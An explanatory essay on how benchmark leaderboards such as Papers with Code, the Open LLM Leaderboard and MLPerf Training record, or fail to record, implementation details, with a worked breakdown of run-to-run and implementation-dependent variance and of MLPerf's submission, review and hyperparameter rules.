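# What benchmark leaderboards such as MLPerf and Papers with Code record about implementation, and what they miss

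## What does a leaderboard number stand for, and what is implementation-dependent variance?

A machine-learning leaderboard is a public table that ranks results on a fixed task by a fixed metric. One row might read "EfficientNet-B7, image classification, ImageNet, top-1 accuracy, 0.844". *AxCell* (Kardas, Czapla and colleagues, 2020) gives this result as an example of what software should extract from research papers. EfficientNet-B7 is a neural network that labels photographs, and ImageNet is a large public collection of labelled photographs. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test photographs for which the network's first guess is right, in this case about 84 in every 100.

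A benchmark is a fixed test for comparing methods, made up of a task, a dataset and a metric. The state of the art is the best result reported so far on a benchmark. Without a shared table of results, authors choose their own baselines, the older systems they try to beat, and their choices vary widely. Kardas and colleagues cite a survey of ten language-modelling papers submitted to one 2018 conference, in which the best baseline differed between papers by more than 50 points of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A leaderboard solves this problem, but it doesn't show how anyone obtained the numbers.

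Suppose someone wants to get 0.844 again. The obvious place to start is the paper behind the row, where Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, report 84.3%, a tenth of a point less. That sounds too small to matter. But the best earlier network, GPipe, also stood at 84.3%, so the missing tenth decides whether EfficientNet-B7 takes first place alone or shares it. (Tan and Le's larger point, that their network is 8.4 times smaller than GPipe, survives either way. A table sorted by accuracy doesn't show it.)

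The implementation is all the code, software versions, hardware, numeric precision, settings and evaluation procedure that turned the network described in a paper into a number. A large part of it is the framework, the software library in which people write and run a model, such as PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX. In *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking*, Li, Dakkak and colleagues (2019) complain that researchers who share code often leave out details that others need. They single out input preparation, where such omissions can make a big difference. Some libraries load a photograph's colours in the order red, green, blue, and others use blue, green, red. A network trained on one order will run on the other without any error message, but its predictions change. Li and colleagues demonstrate this on single photographs, so their examples don't show how much such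 a mistake lowers accuracy over a whole test set.

All of that concerns testing a network that is already trained. Training it afresh brings in hyperparameters, the settings that a researcher chooses before training starts, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the network's weights) and the batch size (how many examples go into each update). It also brings in chance, because training usually begins from random weights and takes the examples in a random order. The computer generates these random choices from a number called a random seed, so the same seed should give the same choices. Even then, two runs may not match, because some hardware does not repeat its arithmetic exactly. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, did 200 training runs with every seed fixed to measure this numerical noise. They recommend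 treating any benchmark score as one draw of a random variable.

Run-to-run variation is the spread in results when the same implementation is run again with a new seed or on the same kind of hardware. Implementation-dependent variance is the spread across different implementations of a method or model under the same name. A single row in a table doesn't show how large either one is.

### Who runs the model, and what the table ranks

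Leaderboards differ a good deal in how much of this they control, mostly because different people do the running.

Papers with Code, a popular website that hosted leaderboards for many areas of machine learning, did not run any tests itself. Contributors copied numbers from papers, and the AxCell software later helped by reading the papers' tables and proposing entries for a person to review. AxCell defines a leaderboard by a task, a dataset and a metric name, and any paper with a matching number can join it, so two neighbouring rows could come from different laboratories, with different code and hardware and very different amounts of tuning. Where one paper has several matching results, the software keeps the best. *A Position Paper on the Automatic Generation of Machine Learning Leaderboards* (Timmer, Wan and Hou, 2025) finds that most software of this type does the same, and warns that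 this can leave out negative results and bias the picture. The site closed in July 2025, according to the course provider Coursera, though its data is still public. In May 2026, *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Niels, 2026) described a revival of the site by an employee of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The revived site had about 3,000 results at that point.

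MLPerf is a family of benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons. Participating companies and laboratories run the benchmarks on their own machines, under common rules, and submit their results with their code. MLCommons can change or invalidate a result after publication, and it keeps a log of such changes.

MLPerf also ranks something other than the quality of a model. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* defines the score in MLPerf Training as the wall-clock time that a system needs to train a model to a set quality target, a metric known as time to train. For one image-classification benchmark the target was 75.90% accuracy on ImageNet. In the EfficientNet row accuracy is the result, and the length of training doesn't come into it. In MLPerf Training accuracy is the condition of entry and the clock supplies the result. First place is no evidence of a better model, because in MLPerf's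 Closed division everybody has to use the same model as the reference implementation, the official code that defines the benchmark. (The Open division allows other models.)

Differences in software and hardware made it harder to compare methods on Papers with Code. People use MLPerf's Closed division to compare chips and frameworks, so the unwanted variation there comes from anything else that affects the time, such as a lucky random seed.

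The Open LLM Leaderboard ranked large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Hugging Face, rather than the entrants, ran every model, using the same hardware, the same settings and one fixed version of an evaluation harness, the code that prompts a language model, reads its answer and scores it. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* says the company did this because a team there had found it nearly impossible to reproduce the published scores of several models. The scores came without reproducible code, and in most cases the developers had used prompts or an evaluation set-up that gave their model its best chance. Hugging Face counts more than 11,000 models evaluated since 2023 and now lists the leaderboard among its archived projects.

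Rerunning everything makes the rows comparable with one another, but it doesn't make the harness the right one. As the public harness changed, people who used newer versions began to get scores that differed from the leaderboard's. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes a comparison of several implementations of one multiple-choice test, in which the choice of implementation changed the models' ranking.

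### Splitting a result into parts

It helps to write a result as a sum:

result = method effect + implementation effect + run-to-run noise

The method effect is how well a method does on average across the reasonable ways of implementing it, which is what most readers of a leaderboard want to know. The implementation effect is how far one implementation scores above or below that average. Noise is the variation in score between runs of the same implementation.

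Now suppose a laboratory runs its one implementation with n different seeds and reports the average. Lucky and unlucky seeds tend to cancel, so the noise shrinks. The implementation effect is the same in all n runs, so averaging leaves it exactly where it was. If the two are independent of each other, then

variance of the average = implementation variance + (seed variance) / n

If, for illustration, the standard deviation is 0.5 points between implementations and 0.3 points between seeds, the average of five seeds from one implementation has a variance of 0.25 + 0.09/5 = 0.268, or a standard deviation of about 0.52 points. The standard deviation would be 0.58 with one seed and 0.50 with a hundred, and more seeds would not bring it below 0.50. Averaging five independent implementations with one seed each would reduce it to 0.26, with the same number of training runs as the five-seed case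 but much more programming.

The laboratory can't see any of this from its own results. Its five runs differ only by seed, so it would calculate a standard error of 0.3/√5, or 0.13 points. That is correct for the variation between seeds, but about four times too small as the uncertainty in the method's score.

Bouthillier and colleagues derive a more general version. If k runs share some fixed choice, each with variance V, and ρ is the average correlation between them, the variance of their average is V/k + ((k − 1)/k)ρV. As k grows the expression approaches ρV and stays there. (With V = 0.34 and ρ = 0.25/0.34, five runs give 0.268 again.)

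They also measured how much this matters, on five tasks that ranged from image classification to predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. Their ideal procedure searches for new hyperparameters before every run, while a faster one searches once and reuses the result. When only the initial weights varied from run to run, which is close to what most papers do, the faster procedure levelled off at the precision of about two ideal runs, even with a hundred runs on the task where it did best. Varying everything except the hyperparameter search worked much better. It matched the precision of between 2 and 100 ideal runs, depending on the task, and a hundred such runs took 21 hours of computing, compared with 1,070 for the ideal procedure. Each task used a single codebase, so the experiment doesn't measure differences between codebases. But it is good evidence that a large part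 of the variance often remains however many seeds are added.

The same reasoning applies to anything else that stays fixed between runs, including the test questions. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) analyses 16 models that each attempted 99 programming problems five times. For the median model, unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by only 14%. The remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of problems in the benchmark.

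The simple sum assumes that an implementation adds the same amount to every method, but an implementation can suit one model better than another. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, include a separate term for this fit. They ran five language models under five agent harnesses on 107 medical tasks, with three seeds, for 8,025 runs in all. (An agent harness is the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in many steps.) They then split the variation in scores among the model, the harness, the fit between the two, and repeated runs. The harness and the fit together accounted for about a quarter of the variation, and no harness was best for every model and task. Subtracting one score from another removes an implementation effect that is the same for both models, but it doesn't remove the fit, so a comparison can still favour one model even when a single operator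 reruns everything in the same implementation.

Researchers also choose their implementations rather than drawing them at random, and they have reasons to choose ones that make their own method look better. Reporting the best run has a similar effect. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 points between seeds, the best of five runs averages about 0.35 points above the true mean. The variance formula doesn't account for this bias.

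Evaluators can also easily make the opposite mistake and read noise as an effect of the implementation. *Why benchmarking is hard*, from Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own model evaluations, reports that the open model gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The score depended on the prompt and on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. But repeated runs of a single implementation varied in that range too, so the spread doesn't by itself show implementation-dependent variance. To estimate the implementation effect, an evaluator needs several implementations and several runs of each.

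### Repeating a run and reproducing a finding

Those two requirements correspond to an older distinction between repeatability and reproducibility. In *Expanding search in the space of empirical ML*, Woods (2018) uses "repeatability" to mean recreating a particular paper's results exactly, and "reproducibility" to mean reaching the same conclusion after changing parts of the experiment that shouldn't matter. Other authors use the words differently, which causes confusion.

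For the EfficientNet row, repeating means running the code that Tan and Le released and checking whether it reaches 84.3%. Reproducing means writing the network again from its description, perhaps in another framework, and checking whether it still matches GPipe's accuracy at a fraction of the size. Repeating the run with new seeds measures the noise, but measuring the implementation effect requires new code. That effect is the same in every copy of the released code, so a bug that adds half a point will add it every time.

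Woods therefore sees some value in an incomplete recipe. If independent researchers follow it and reach a different conclusion, something that everyone assumed was irrelevant must matter. Woods gives the example of experiments on rats, in which the animals' stress response turned out to depend on whether the experimenter was a man or a woman.

Chris Drummond, whose 2009 paper Woods discusses, went further and argued that exact repetition has little value. That seems too strong, because shared code helps people find errors and makes it much easier to remove one component of a method and see what it contributed. If a new implementation of EfficientNet-B7 reaches only 83.8%, the problem could be in the new code or in the published number, and rerunning the original code is the quickest way to find out which.

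## What did Papers with Code record about each result?

A row on Papers with Code usually came from one cell of a table in a paper. The site also copied some leaderboards whole. Its *sota-extractor*, which documents the format of the site's public data, lists six outside sources, including a hand-made collection of results on language tasks and the leaderboard of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which has a hidden test set. For other rows, the site relied on volunteers, who opened a paper in a labelling interface and entered a task, dataset, metric and score. Other users could then check and correct the entry.

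By 2020 the AxCell software was doing part of this work. According to Kardas and colleagues, it started from a paper's LaTeX source, the typesetting file in which tables are still divided into cells. It first sorted the tables into main results, ablations (comparisons of variants of the paper's own method) and irrelevant tables. Hyperparameter tables counted as irrelevant, so even when researchers had put their training settings in a table, the software discarded it at this first step.

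AxCell then labels each cell that contains words according to whether it names a dataset, a metric, the paper's own model or someone else's model. It uses these labels, the caption and the surrounding text to match each number to one of 3,445 known leaderboards. Finally, it drops the uncertain matches and all results for other people's models, and keeps the best remaining number for each leaderboard.

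The filter drops the scores a paper reports for other people's models. This makes sense because authors often copy those scores from earlier papers. But sometimes they have rerun a rival method in their own code and got a different score, so the filter also removes direct evidence that scores vary with implementation.

AxCell wasn't accurate enough to work alone. Its F1 score, which combines the share of extracted results that are right with the share of true results found, was 28.7 out of 100 for task, dataset, metric and score together, and 56.1 without the score. When it got the dataset wrong in papers on image segmentation, it had most often confused a validation set with a test set. So on the live site, a person selected a table cell and AxCell suggested the five most likely leaderboards. A careful volunteer could catch a number assigned to the wrong leaderboard, but had only the paper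 to check it against.

### The fields in a row

Papers with Code's *Evaluation Table Models*, part of the manual for the site's programming interface, lists everything that a row could hold. A contributor had to supply only the metric values and a piece of text called "methodology". The paper, the date of the evaluation and a link to an outside source, such as a competition, were all optional. The downloadable tables also had room for links to code and to trained models, and a separate file connected papers with code repositories. Between them, these sources covered the following:

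| Information | What the data had |
|---|---|
| Task, dataset, metric, score | Yes |
| Model | A name, as free text |
| Paper | Title, address and date |
| Extra training data | Yes or no, with "no" as the default |
| Trained weights | Optional links |
| Code | Links to repositories, with no field for the version |
| Framework | A label for each repository, with no version number |
| Hyperparameters and tuning budget | No field |
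| Hardware, numeric precision, software versions | No field |
| Seeds, number of runs, spread across runs | No field |

The flag for extra training data is the only field about how the model was trained. It is useful because a network trained on millions of additional images has an advantage on ImageNet. But new entries started at "no", so a "no" could mean either that the model used only the standard data or that the contributor never changed the setting. The flag also doesn't record the amount of extra data, so a model trained on a million extra images and one trained on a billion would both be marked "yes".

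Papers with Code recorded a single value for each metric. If one laboratory entered the average of ten runs and another entered its best run out of ten, the two rows would look alike. Rows from a team that tried three hyperparameter settings and a team that tried three thousand would also look alike, although extra tuning alone can account for a reported gain. Someone could have typed such details into the text field, but nothing prompted them to.

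Even the link to the paper left some doubt about which version a score came from, because authors sometimes change scores when they revise a posted paper. Such a revision may explain why the two published scores for EfficientNet-B7 differ by a tenth of a point.

### What a code link leaves out

The link beside a score on Papers with Code often did not lead to the program that produced the score, though a reader could easily assume from the site's name that it did. Hugging Face's *links between paper and code*, an archived copy of the site's file, has one line for each pairing of a paper with a repository. Each line gives the two addresses, a framework label such as "pytorch" or "tf" (TensorFlow), and three yes-or-no flags: whether the code is official, whether the paper mentions it, and whether the repository mentions the paper.

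Most of the lines at the top of the file link papers to unofficial code. One connects *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, which describes a program that plays at superhuman strength, to a repository called ThinkingTicTacToe. Another connects *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, a well-known paper, to a version that other programmers wrote in the Keras library. That version is useful, but it didn't produce the paper's score. The "official" flag helps identify such links, but it is sometimes wrong. It is set to false for "oldage-paper-code-released", a repository that looks very much like the authors' own code for a paper on death rates in old age.

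Even when the link leads to the authors' repository, the file has no column for the commit, the identifier of one saved version of the code. A reader needs the commit to recover the program used in the experiment, because repositories change as people fix bugs, update libraries and alter default settings. The file also has no column for the command that started the run, and a repository that covers a family of networks may contain dozens of possible settings. The link belongs to the paper as a whole, so a reader can't use it to tell which settings go with which result.

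A link to trained weights is more exact, because anyone can use the weights to test the same network again. But readers can't tell from them how many other networks the authors trained and rejected.

### One result beside its paper

AxCell's own headline result shows how much can disappear. Kardas and colleagues compared it with an earlier system, TDMS-IE, on a collection of language-processing papers. As leaderboard rows, the comparison would look like this:

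| Model | Task | Dataset | Micro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AxCell | Results extraction | NLP-TDMS | 25.8 |
| TDMS-IE | Results extraction | NLP-TDMS | 7.5 |

AxCell's score is more than three times as high as TDMS-IE's, but according to the paper, the two systems read different files. TDMS-IE worked from PDFs, in which it is hard to tell where one table cell ends and the next begins, while AxCell had the LaTeX source. The comparison also covers only the papers in the dataset that had LaTeX source available. Kardas and colleagues say the methods are "not fully comparable". Some of AxCell's lead must come from its better input, which the two rows don't show.

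According to the appendix, the team trained its networks on a single Nvidia V100 graphics processor. For the part that classifies tables, it searched over several dropout settings (dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training), four batch sizes and two levels of numeric precision, with five random seeds for each combination. It then kept the model that did best on a validation set. This is good reporting, detailed enough for a reader of the paper to judge the result fairly. But a Papers with Code row would include only the 25.8, not the search, the seeds or the hardware. If AxCell processed this paper, it should classify the hyperparameter tables as irrelevant.

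In 2021 the team tried to include some of this information through model-index, a file that the maintainers of a software library could fill in for display on the site. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, reproduces the instructions. One sample entry, for an image classifier called Inception v3, lists its top-1 accuracy on ImageNet (74.67%), training data, number of parameters and hardware ("8x V100 GPUs"). Another, for a network called RexNet, lists 400 epochs (passes through the training data) and a batch size of 512.

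Those are the right kinds of facts, but none of them appears in both samples. The first gives the hardware but not the length of training, and the second does the reverse. Every field except the name was optional, so real entries could be just as inconsistent.

The Inception entry links to a paper from December 2015 but lists the V100, which Nvidia didn't launch until 2017. If the hardware line is right, it describes a later training run by somebody else, so the paper, weights and hardware may not all belong to one experiment. The entry is only a sample in a set of instructions, and perhaps nobody meant it to be accurate. The developers last updated model-index in June 2021, four months after they created it.

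### Sotabench, or running the code

The team had made a more ambitious attempt in October 2019, when it launched sotabench, a free service that ran people's code and compared the score with the published one. Synced's *Sotabench* (2019) reports that the service opened with eight benchmarks, including ImageNet and several translation tests, and that contributors could use its graphics processors for free.

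Papers with Code's *ImageNet*, the guide to the image-classification benchmark, explains how sotabench scored models. The owner of a repository added a short file that loaded a model and ran it on the test data, along with a list of the software libraries to install. Whenever the owner saved a new version to the repository's main branch, the sotabench server ran the file and stored the score. If the model's name and paper matched a recorded result, the server compared the two scores. Dynamically Typed's *Papers with Code sotabench* adds that a score could differ from the published one by a margin set for each benchmark and still count as a match. Papers with Code's *Welcome to sotabencheval!* says the service accepted models from any framework.

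A sotabench score was far better than a link to code, because it came from a known version of the code, with a list of the libraries, on machines that a third party controlled. But the sample code loads a network with the option "pretrained=True", so the server fetched weights that somebody had already trained and ran only the final test. That test could reveal a wrong colour order or an inflated score, but not whether a fresh training run would reach the same accuracy, or how much tuning and luck had gone into the first one. Retraining every network at every new version of its code would have cost vastly more, so it's understandable that the team didn't do it.

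The owner could still choose some details of the test. By default the service shrank each photograph with bilinear interpolation, but the guide's full example, for a network called ResNeXt-101, uses bicubic interpolation, another way of calculating the new pixels. Both are reasonable, but the same weights may score slightly differently under each. Anyone who read the code could see the change, but the ImageNet page that Synced described had no column for the resizing method. It had columns for accuracy, speed, the paper and whether the code reached the reported accuracy.

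Synced also mentions Reddit users who feared that people would cheat, and replies that deceit would be easy to spot on such a public platform. That is probably true of a program that looks up the answers, but it is less convincing for a network secretly trained on the test photographs, since nobody can see that by reading the code.

The service seems to have shut down gradually, without an announcement. According to Ecosyste.ms, the service's evaluation library was last changed in March 2024. It is unclear when the servers stopped.

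### An index of code, and its closure

Papers with Code was mainly used as an index, so it would be unfair to judge it only as a record of experiments. A researcher who read about a method could find a working version in a minute or two, instead of guessing at search terms. Niels Rogge of Hugging Face announced the revived site in June 2026 in *Reviving Papers with Code* (nielz_r, 2026). In a reply, a user called jeffreysmith, who says he acquired the original site for Facebook (now Meta) and managed its team there, writes that younger researchers have "no real feel" for how inefficient the work was before the site's founders brought some structure to it.

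That defence seems right to me as far as finding code goes, and a second point supports it.

Volunteers could copy only what the papers contained, and requiring seeds and hardware for every entry might have left the site with very few results. The missing details become a problem when readers treat the index as a ranking of methods, which the layout of the tables encouraged.

This account of the site's history comes mostly from *Papers with Code, retired* (2026) by Codesota, a rival that wants to replace it. By Codesota's account, Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor launched Papers with Code in July 2018, and Facebook (now Meta) bought it in December 2019. On July 24 and 25, 2025, visitors began to see error messages, with no warning from Meta. Within days the address led to Trending Papers, a Hugging Face page that lists popular research with links to its code. Coursera notes that the two services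 differ on leaderboards, and that on the old site any researcher could submit a result from any model.

Codesota counts 5,628 datasets and 79,817 links between papers and code among what went offline. Those figures are probably from an earlier date, because Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive*, which holds the rescued data, lists about 15,000 datasets and 300,000 links.

### Do the successors record more?

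Rogge's new site uses AI agents to read papers and build the leaderboards. Rogge checks the results, apparently by comparing each number with its paper rather than running the model again. According to nielz_r, the site began with high-impact papers already known to be state of the art, such as those on the Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 language models. A paper can still have several linked repositories. The only real addition about implementation is a set of "harness reports" for tests of coding agents. The announcement includes nothing about seeds, hardware, tuning or the spread across runs.

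Researchers call this kind of work automatic leaderboard generation. Timmer and colleagues compare ten systems built for it, including AxCell. Six extract a best score, though this is uncertain for one of them. Three extract no score, and the scope of the tenth is undefined. None of the ten collects hyperparameters.

Systems also struggled for a long time to read the numbers correctly. They typically reached an F1 above 80 when they had to find only the task, dataset and metric, but GPT-4 reached about 70 for scores in a 2024 study. Current models are much stronger, so accuracy is probably a smaller obstacle now. The designers' choice of what to extract matters more, because a system that looks only for the best score will leave out everything else even if it makes no errors.

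Even the scores of these systems depend on how the evaluation is implemented. Timmer and colleagues repeated one of the 2024 experiments and calculated the same system's recall, the share of true results it recovered, in two ways. Recall was 47.53% when they averaged it paper by paper and 34.92% when they pooled all the results first.

They recommend that future leaderboards list every reported result, including baselines and ablations, and add details such as hyperparameters, so that readers can filter the rows themselves. They admit that the software would have to extract far more from each paper and that the table would be harder to read.

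Human annotators for *MetaLead* (2026) recorded 3,568 results from 43 machine-learning papers, or about 83 per paper, where AxCell would keep one for each leaderboard. But the team chose not to break results down by finer experimental conditions, and its extraction methods cover only the main body of a paper. Those methods would miss the seeds and batch sizes that Kardas and colleagues, like many researchers, put in an appendix.

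Two other successors aim to record the run. Codesota promises that every submission will include a fixed version of the code, a description of the software environment and a seed, and that it won't list a result if the code doesn't run. It makes an exception for commercial models that outsiders can reach only through a company's servers. For those it publishes a dated source, the prompt template and a copy of the company's description of the model. The exception is sensible, but it means that nobody at Codesota has reproduced some of the listed results.

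The other is SOTAVerified, which uberdavid, a machine-learning researcher at Meta, built independently and announced in March 2026. It starts from the old site's data and lets anyone add a reproduction, with the hardware and a log of the run. When announced, it had about 59,000 benchmark results, and uberdavid had reproduced work from two papers on a single RTX 3090 graphics card.

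## What does MLPerf record, and how do its rules limit variance?

Codesota and SOTAVerified seek results that come with code and a record of the run, both of which MLPerf has required since its early rounds. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) lists three parts of an entry: a system description, the log files from the training runs, and all the code and libraries needed to repeat those runs. MLCommons publishes the whole package with the result.

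MLPerf's system description is a file with fixed fields, most of them compulsory under the May 2024 submission rules. Submitters have to give the number of machines, the model of processor and accelerator (the chip, usually a GPU, that does most of the arithmetic), the memory, the storage, the network between the machines and the cooling. They also have to list the operating system, the framework and the other software. One sample entry in the rules gives the framework as TensorFlow 1.14 and adds the commit, which a code link on Papers with Code never included. Another lists the exact versions of the compiler and of the Nvidia libraries that carry out the calculations. The accelerator's clock speed is optional, even though it affects performance, but one sample reports overclocking in the free-text field for hardware notes.

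The code comes with scripts that set up the machine, prepare the dataset and run the benchmark. Some companies also publish instructions for outsiders. *Reproducing AMD MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission Result* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026) explains step by step how to rerun AMD's entries in the June 2026 round. NVIDIA published similar instructions for its entries in version 5.0. Users who have the hardware follow NVIDIA's instructions to build a container (a package that holds a program together with its libraries), download the data, start the training and read the result from the logs.

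Each training run has its own log. Hong's *llama 3.1 405b compliance checker issue* includes one line from the log of a University of Florida run in October 2025. The line gives a time in milliseconds, a hyperparameter's name and value, and the file and line number of the code that wrote the entry. Other lines record the model's quality at set intervals, so a reader can see how it changed during training.

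Little of this appears in the public results table. According to MLCommons, a Closed row contains the submitter, the main software, a general description of the system, the type and number of chips, and the results. The row also links to the code and the other details.

### Checks before publication

MLCommons' *MLPerf Logging* describes a package checker that every entry goes through first. It runs three smaller programs that check the logs, the system description, and whether the model learned at a plausible rate.

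Under the 2024 schedule, submitters receive a summary of all results half an hour after the deadline and have a week to read their competitors' code and file objections. A review committee decides on the objections in the second week, submitters correct their entries in the third, and MLCommons publishes the results in the fourth. Submitters who are unhappy with how the review is going can withdraw until the Wednesday of the third week.

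Every submitter has a seat on the committee. If the members can't agree, each submitting organisation gets one vote and may vote on its own entry. Non-submitters can break a tie, and if none are available, the rules call for a random number generator.

This is an unusual form of peer review, but competitors probably make good reviewers because they know the tricks and lose something if a rival gets away with one. The committee may still waive a fault that changes performance by less than 2% and doesn't affect the ranking, if the submitter promises to fix it next time. Its discussions are confidential, so outsiders can't tell which published results contain a waived fault.

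### The reference implementation and the Closed division

The reviewers need something to compare the code with. Mattson and colleagues explain that giving everybody the same program would be unfair because the hardware and software are too diverse. Code that runs well on one company's chip may run badly, or not at all, on another's.

MLPerf provides a reference implementation for each benchmark and lets submitters rewrite it. Nobody has optimised the reference for speed, and Mattson and colleagues warn against using it to judge performance. MLCommons' *Contributing*, a guide to writing these references, asks for short, readable code with a fixed version of every library. The calculations must use 32-bit numbers or a particular 16-bit format, and the program must run on at least one standard machine from a list.

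A Closed entry must be mathematically equivalent to the reference. Mattson and colleagues define equivalence to cover the network, how its weights are initialized, the optimizer (the rule that uses errors to update the weights), the training schedule, and the processing and order of the data. An Open entry can change the network, the optimizer and the treatment of the data, but must use the same dataset and quality metric.

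Submitters in the Closed division can still choose their framework, write their own low-level code, divide the work among chips as they like, and use lower-precision arithmetic than the reference does. Dell's *MLPerf Training introduction* lists the number formats that MLPerf had approved in advance for version 3.0, which range from 64 bits down to 4. A 4-bit format can represent only sixteen different values, so it saves a lot of time but loses a lot of detail. MLPerf can allow this because the model still has to reach the quality target, so if low precision slows learning, the extra training time counts in the result.

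Equivalent programs may not be identical, because two programs can follow the same formula but round differently at every step. Frameworks also carry out some standard operations in different ways.

### Which settings may change

A system with eight thousand chips needs a larger batch size than one with eight to keep all its chips busy, and a model trained on larger batches generally has to train for more epochs to reach the same quality. In MLCommons' measurements, RetinaNet, a network that finds objects in photographs, needs 4 epochs at a batch size of 256 and about 15 at 4,096. The learning rate usually has to change with the batch size.

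MLPerf therefore can't fix every hyperparameter. But if it fixed none, some of the top results would go to whoever could pay for the longest search. Mattson (2020) notes in a set of slides that such tuning is expensive and can be unfair.

As a compromise, MLPerf lets submitters tune a short list of settings. In the early rounds, they could tune the batch size and the learning-rate schedule on all benchmarks that used ordinary gradient descent, and a few benchmarks allowed extra choices, such as between two versions of one optimizer. For Llama 3.1 8B, a language model added in version 5.1, MLCommons lets submitters change only the batch size, the learning rate and the number of warm-up samples, over which the learning rate climbs gradually to its full value. Other settings, such as the penalty on large weights, must match the reference.

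Some of the remaining settings follow from the batch size by a formula. Hong's log line came from training Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model, for which the checker requires

decay steps = ⌈1,200,000 × 1,152 / batch size⌉ − warm-up steps

The decay steps are the updates over which the learning rate falls again, and the brackets mean rounding up. The formula keeps the schedule the same length in training examples, whatever the batch size. Hong used a batch size of 1,008 and 9,143 warm-up steps, so the correct number of decay steps was 1,371,429 − 9,143 = 1,362,286. The log contained 1,362,287, and the checker rejected it.

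Hong is surely right that the training itself was fine. In MLCommons' measurements, this model reaches its target after about 272 steps at a similar batch size, so one step more or less in a schedule of 1.36 million can't have mattered. A checker that allowed some tolerance would be easier on submitters, but an exact rule treats everyone alike, and nobody has to argue about it during the review.

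Even with a short list, one submitter may find much better settings than another. MLPerf therefore allows hyperparameter borrowing, in which a submitter copies a competitor's hyperparameters for a benchmark during the review, reruns it and replaces the old result. Nothing else about the hardware or software may change. Under the 2024 schedule, submitters must declare borrowing by the Monday of the third week and submit final results by that Wednesday.

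Slides from the 2019 Hot Chips conference justify hyperparameter borrowing on the grounds that good hyperparameters are expensive to find and that finding them is "not the point of the benchmark". Mattson and colleagues report that borrowing improved several entries in the first two rounds. Most borrowing was between systems of similar size, but the settings carried over between different kinds of chip, number formats and software. This is good evidence that part of the original gap between those entries came from tuning.

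Borrowing helps less if a system is much larger than all the others, because nobody else will have suitable settings to copy.

### Choosing the quality target

MLPerf Training stops the clock when the model reaches its target quality, so the target affects how much the times vary. Mattson and colleagues set the targets close to the best published results for each model. A low target would take less computation to reach, but it would let submitters use shortcuts that speed up early training and damage the final model. It would also make the times vary more. In five runs of the reference for ResNet-50, an image classifier, accuracy fluctuated much more in the first 30 epochs than later.

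A target can be too high as well. Accuracy typically rises quickly at first and then levels off, and on the flat part a tiny difference in accuracy corresponds to a large difference in training time. Roughly,

spread in training length = spread in accuracy / slope of the curve

Two runs of the same program might differ in accuracy by 0.1 percentage points at any given moment. They would then reach the target about one epoch apart if accuracy were still rising by 0.1 points per epoch, but about ten epochs apart if it were rising by only 0.01 points per epoch.

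MLCommons therefore advises benchmark designers to run the reference with 10 to 100 seeds, plot accuracy against training length and choose a target just after the bend in the curve. Every seed has to reach the target, so some targets are slightly below the best published figures.

The designers also have to decide how often to test the model, because a run that narrowly misses the target has to continue until the next test. GPT-3 needed about 580,000 training samples, and MLCommons calculated that with 14 tests per run, a near miss would add about 41,000 samples, or 7% of the training. It chose to test every 24,576 samples instead, which reduces the addition to 4% but raises the overhead of testing from 5% to about 8% of the training.

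### How many runs

Even then, two runs of the same entry can take different amounts of time, so MLPerf requires several. MLCommons drops the fastest and the slowest and averages the rest. If five runs take 50, 51, 52, 53 and 70 minutes, the plain average is 55.2 minutes and the MLPerf result is 52.

Dropping the fastest and slowest of five runs prevents a single extreme run from skewing the result, and makes the average only slightly more variable. If the times follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average of the middle three has a standard deviation of 0.48σ, compared with 0.45σ for the average of all five.

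Mattson and colleagues chose the number of runs by studying how the reference implementations behaved. Vision benchmarks got five runs, enough to put 90% of entries from the same system within 5% of one another. The other benchmarks got ten runs, for a looser margin of 10%. According to the Hot Chips slides, halving the uncertainty takes four times as many runs, which is very expensive, so the group "settled for high margins of error". MLCommons' results page now gives the uncertainty as very roughly plus or minus 2.5% for imaging and 5% for everything else, which appear to be the same margins expressed differently.

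The required number now varies more. Dell's list for version 3.0 ranges from 3 runs for GPT-3 to 40 for 3D U-Net, which outlines organs in medical scans and has a very small training set. When a new benchmark joins, the working group looks at the cost of a run and at the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. MLCommons gives these figures from version 5.1 as a guide:

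| Benchmark | Batch size | Average training needed | Coefficient of variation | Runs required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2,304 | 368,640 samples | 0.03 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 161,587 samples | 0.03 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 345,907 samples | 0.07 | 10 |
| Llama 2 70B LoRA | 8 | 3,187 samples | 0.10 | 10 |
| BERT | 256 | 2,552,704 samples | 0.09 | 10 |
| BERT | 16,384 | 5,504,307 samples | 0.03 | 10 |
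| RetinaNet | 256 | 4 epochs | 0.00 | 5 |
| RetinaNet | 320 | 4.15 epochs | 0.09 | 5 |

(BERT is an older language model. LoRA is a cheap way of adapting a trained model, by training a small set of extra weights.)

The table measures how much training the reference needed, not how long it took, but the two should be nearly proportional on a given machine. BERT varies less at the large batch size and Llama 3.1 8B varies more, so the table shows no general rule about batch size and the group has to measure each case.

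RetinaNet's training can still vary by chance despite the zero, because its results appear to come in whole epochs, which hides small differences between runs. When the batch size rose slightly to 320, the coefficient went from 0.00 to 0.09 because a few runs needed a fifth epoch. The mean and standard deviation at that size fit seventeen runs of four epochs and three of five.

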